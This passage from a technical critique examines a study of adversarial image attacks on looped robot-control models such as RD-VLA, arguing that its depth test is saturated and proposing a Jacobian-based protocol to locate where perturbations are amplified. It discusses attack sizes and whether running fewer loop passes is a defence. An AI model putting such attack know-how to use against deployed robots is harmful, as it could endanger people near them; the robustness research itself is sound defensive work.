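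Another of their results undermines this conclusion. With 12 passes, they also ran the attack at half the perturbation size. The mean command change was 1.510 at 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255, a difference of less than 2%. If the response were linear, halving the perturbation would have reduced the change to 0.768. The output is saturated at both sizes, including the 8/255 used in the depth test.

A simple calculation shows why a saturated test cannot decide the question. Suppose the command change cannot exceed 1.54, and an attack of 8/255 would produce a change of 0.8 if the loop did not amplify it. Let every pass amplify it by 1.192. Without the limit, the changes would be as follows:

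| Attack and depth | Change without the limit | Change with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 4 passes | 1.6 | 1.54 |
| 8/255, 8 passes | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 8/255, 12 passes | 6.6 | 1.54 |
| 4/255, 12 passes | 3.3 | 1.54 |

This hypothetical loop amplifies deviations at every pass, but its measured results would stay flat as depth and attack size increase, like RD-VLA's. A loop that didn't amplify them at all would give the same results if the encoder had already saturated the output.

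Trinh and colleagues recognise the saturation and suggest that a large enough perturbation drives the loop to a state that no longer depends on the perturbation's size. They do not apply this explanation to the depth test, where they emphasise that the result lies about 80 standard errors below the prediction. The small standard errors show that the saturated value is stable, but they are not evidence about growth. A doubling was hardly possible anyway, because it would have required a mean command change of about 3.06, and the largest change in an episode averaged only 2.59.

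At this attack size, cutting the loop from 12 passes to four does not restore success or reduce the change in the command, so running fewer passes is not a defence.

### What the loop reads

The prediction of $1.192^K$ also wrongly assumes that the image enters the loop through its starting state. In RD-VLA, that state is random, and Tur and colleagues describe two other routes for the image. A first group of layers turns image features into a fixed set of vectors, which the loop combines with its current state at every pass. Each pass also attends to image features from the language model's last layer, along with the robot's joint and gripper readings.

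RD-VLA rereads its input on every pass, so $L_h^K$ bounds only the effect of a change in the random starting vectors, where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of one pass with respect to the state and $K$ is the number of passes. The bound on the effect of a change in the image rises by 12% between 8 and 12 passes if $L_h = 0.8$, and by a factor of 2.35 if $L_h = 1.192$. If a test with small perturbations found hardly any increase in this effect, the loop probably contracts and has nearly settled.

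The success rates are consistent with a loop that settles quickly. Tur and colleagues report an average of 8.4% after one pass, 40.5% after two, 84.1% after four, 92.6% after eight and 93.0% after 12, with little change up to 32. However, these rates don't measure how sensitive the loop's answer is to the image, and a loop can settle on a fixed point that is still very sensitive to it.

The two papers also differ on training depth. Trinh and colleagues say that RD-VLA was trained with 12 passes, so they treat four as unusual for the model. Tur and colleagues drew the number of passes from a distribution centred near 30. If the tested model was trained that way, eight and 12 passes are also well below its typical training depth.

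### A test that could settle the question

A better test would keep the robot still and examine one control step at a time:

1. Save several hundred observations from clean runs, including images, instructions and robot readings. Run the model on each observation with and without a small change to the image. For RD-VLA, use the same random starting vectors both times.
2. Measure the image change in Euclidean length and halve it until the command change also halves. Use 32-bit arithmetic so that rounding does not hide small differences.
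3. Compute the Jacobian of each stage at the same observation. For RD-VLA, the stages are everything before the loop, the loop itself, and everything after it. Include the connections that carry image features directly to later stages.
4. Repeat the calculation for one, two, four, eight, 12, 24 and 32 passes.

Computing the whole pipeline's Jacobian takes seven backward passes per observation, fewer than the ten gradient steps the attack takes at every control step. Trinh and colleagues computed gradients through all 12 passes with 3.5 GB of memory. The separate stages have many more outputs, so their full Jacobians would take more backward passes, but power iteration can approximate the norms of these Jacobians.

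If errors grow at every pass, the norm of the loop's Jacobian with respect to its image features will keep rising with depth. If the loop contracts, the norm will rise at first and then level off. If Trinh and colleagues' explanation is right, the norm will hardly change after the first few passes, and most of the amplification will appear in the encoder or at the fixed point. Comparing the product of the stage norms with the norm of the whole Jacobian would also show how much the stages' misaligned directions loosen the bound.

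For OpenVLA-OFT, the Jacobian of the head alone would provide the missing counterpart to 856. Dividing a bound that includes every layer by the largest norm of this Jacobian over the saved observations would give a tightness ratio for the head. DeepThinkVLA needs a different measurement because the derivative of its bin choice is zero or undefined. One could record how far the winning bin's score is ahead of the next-highest score, and how many bins the choice moves when that lead disappears.

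These measurements would locate the amplification within each model, but they could not show that loops make robot models fragile in general. Showing that would require comparing several models that have the same encoder, size and training data but differ only in the loop, such as RD-VLA and a version with 12 separately trained blocks.
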